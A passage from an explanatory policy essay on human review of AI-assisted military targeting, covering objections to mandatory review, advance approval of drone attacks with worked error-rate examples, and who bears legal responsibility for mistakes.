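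The Pentagon has a good argument there, since a company can change its terms for commercial reasons and voters can't remove its managers. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and much of the detail in this area is in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier may also know more about its model's failures than the buyer does.

The dispute barely affected the most common use of AI in targeting. Claude reportedly ranked targets in Maven without breaching Anthropic's limits, because a person formally approved each strike. Neither side's position required that person to have time to review the target or a second source to check it against.

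### Objections to mandatory review

Critics of mandatory review most often object to the delay. A fast missile can destroy a ship before approval arrives, and both Directive 3000.09 and Beyer's bill make allowances for missile defence. The objection is weaker for a planned strike, because the side planning it sets the deadline.

A requirement for review can also make an army less careful elsewhere. Suppose an army would accept an error rate of at most 2 per cent from targeting software if nobody checked its output. Because officers will check it, the army accepts software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the officers are rushed and catch only 40 per cent of the errors, about 3 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, which is above the army's own limit. The best response is to measure what reviewers catch, for example with the test cases suggested for image analysts, and to set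 the software's maximum error rate accordingly.

Others argue that human review makes decisions worse because people make more mistakes than machines. Experiments support this for tasks on which the machine is clearly better. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would apply this idea by letting the defence secretary waive its ban on lethal autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The Senate's defence bill included the ban without the waiver.

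An error rate is a poor basis for that decision unless it separates kinds of error. Suppose officers make four mistakes in 100 decisions, all missed launchers, and software makes three, all strikes on houses. The software has the lower error rate but kills more civilians. The software may also make more errors than it did in tests once an enemy learns how to deceive it.

The officer could review the machine's ranking by checking only a few facts that the machine often gets wrong, such as the date of the latest image and whether the building is in civilian use, and otherwise leave the ranking alone. This would take less time than repeating the whole analysis, and would give an officer who is less accurate than the machine fewer chances to spoil a good decision.

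Some people support human review for reasons other than accuracy. In a press release quoted by Axios, Beyer objected to letting any machine decide by itself to kill a person. Lowering the error rate doesn't address that objection, but someone who holds it should also reject a 20-second approval, because the machine has effectively made the decision.

### Approval in advance

When there is no time to review each target, a person can approve an attack in advance within limits on area, time and target type. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must stop or request more input.

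Just Security gives an example of why these limits matter. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's approval covered only the formation.

At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the drones would have to search a circle of about 314 square km. If they arrived after 5 minutes, the circle would cover only about 20 square km. Suppose there is one tractor for every 10 square km, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for tanks. The drones would hit an average of 0.3 tractors in the larger circle and 0.02 in the smaller one. A commander can weigh numbers like these before launch, and could order the drones to turn back after 5 minutes.

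Advance approval gives the reviewer time, and perhaps independent information about the area, but no information about the particular object the drone will hit. It is therefore safest when few civilians could fit the target description, as with "anything flying towards a warship at 900 metres per second". The description "any adult man in this district" would fit almost every civilian man there, and no time limit would make up for that.

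### Who is responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a program chose the target. Just Security adds that commanders and, in some cases, individuals can also be liable under existing law when they use AI. It is often harder to say which person should answer for a mistake.

An officer who approves each target may have little real control over the decision, even though that officer and the commander who ordered the strike are the obvious people to hold responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an officer a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. If superiors allowed 20 seconds for each name and supplied no other evidence, they should bear most of the responsibility for the errors that a longer look would have caught.

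An operator who can only veto can fairly be held responsible for mistakes that were visible in time to stop them. The commander who chose automatic mode and those who judged the system fit for it are responsible for the rest. Under advance approval, the commander who set the limits is responsible for the foreseeable results, such as those of choosing a search area full of tractors. Responsibility is uncertain in Just Security's tank example, where the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer existed. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would reduce this uncertainty by requiring a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

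Naming a commander does not guarantee that anyone will be punished. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so an officer who reasonably believed a false recommendation may have committed no crime. The state still owes redress in that case. Investigators also need to reconstruct what the officer knew. If the software has changed since the strike and nobody kept its output, they may be unable to tell a careless approval from a reasonable one.
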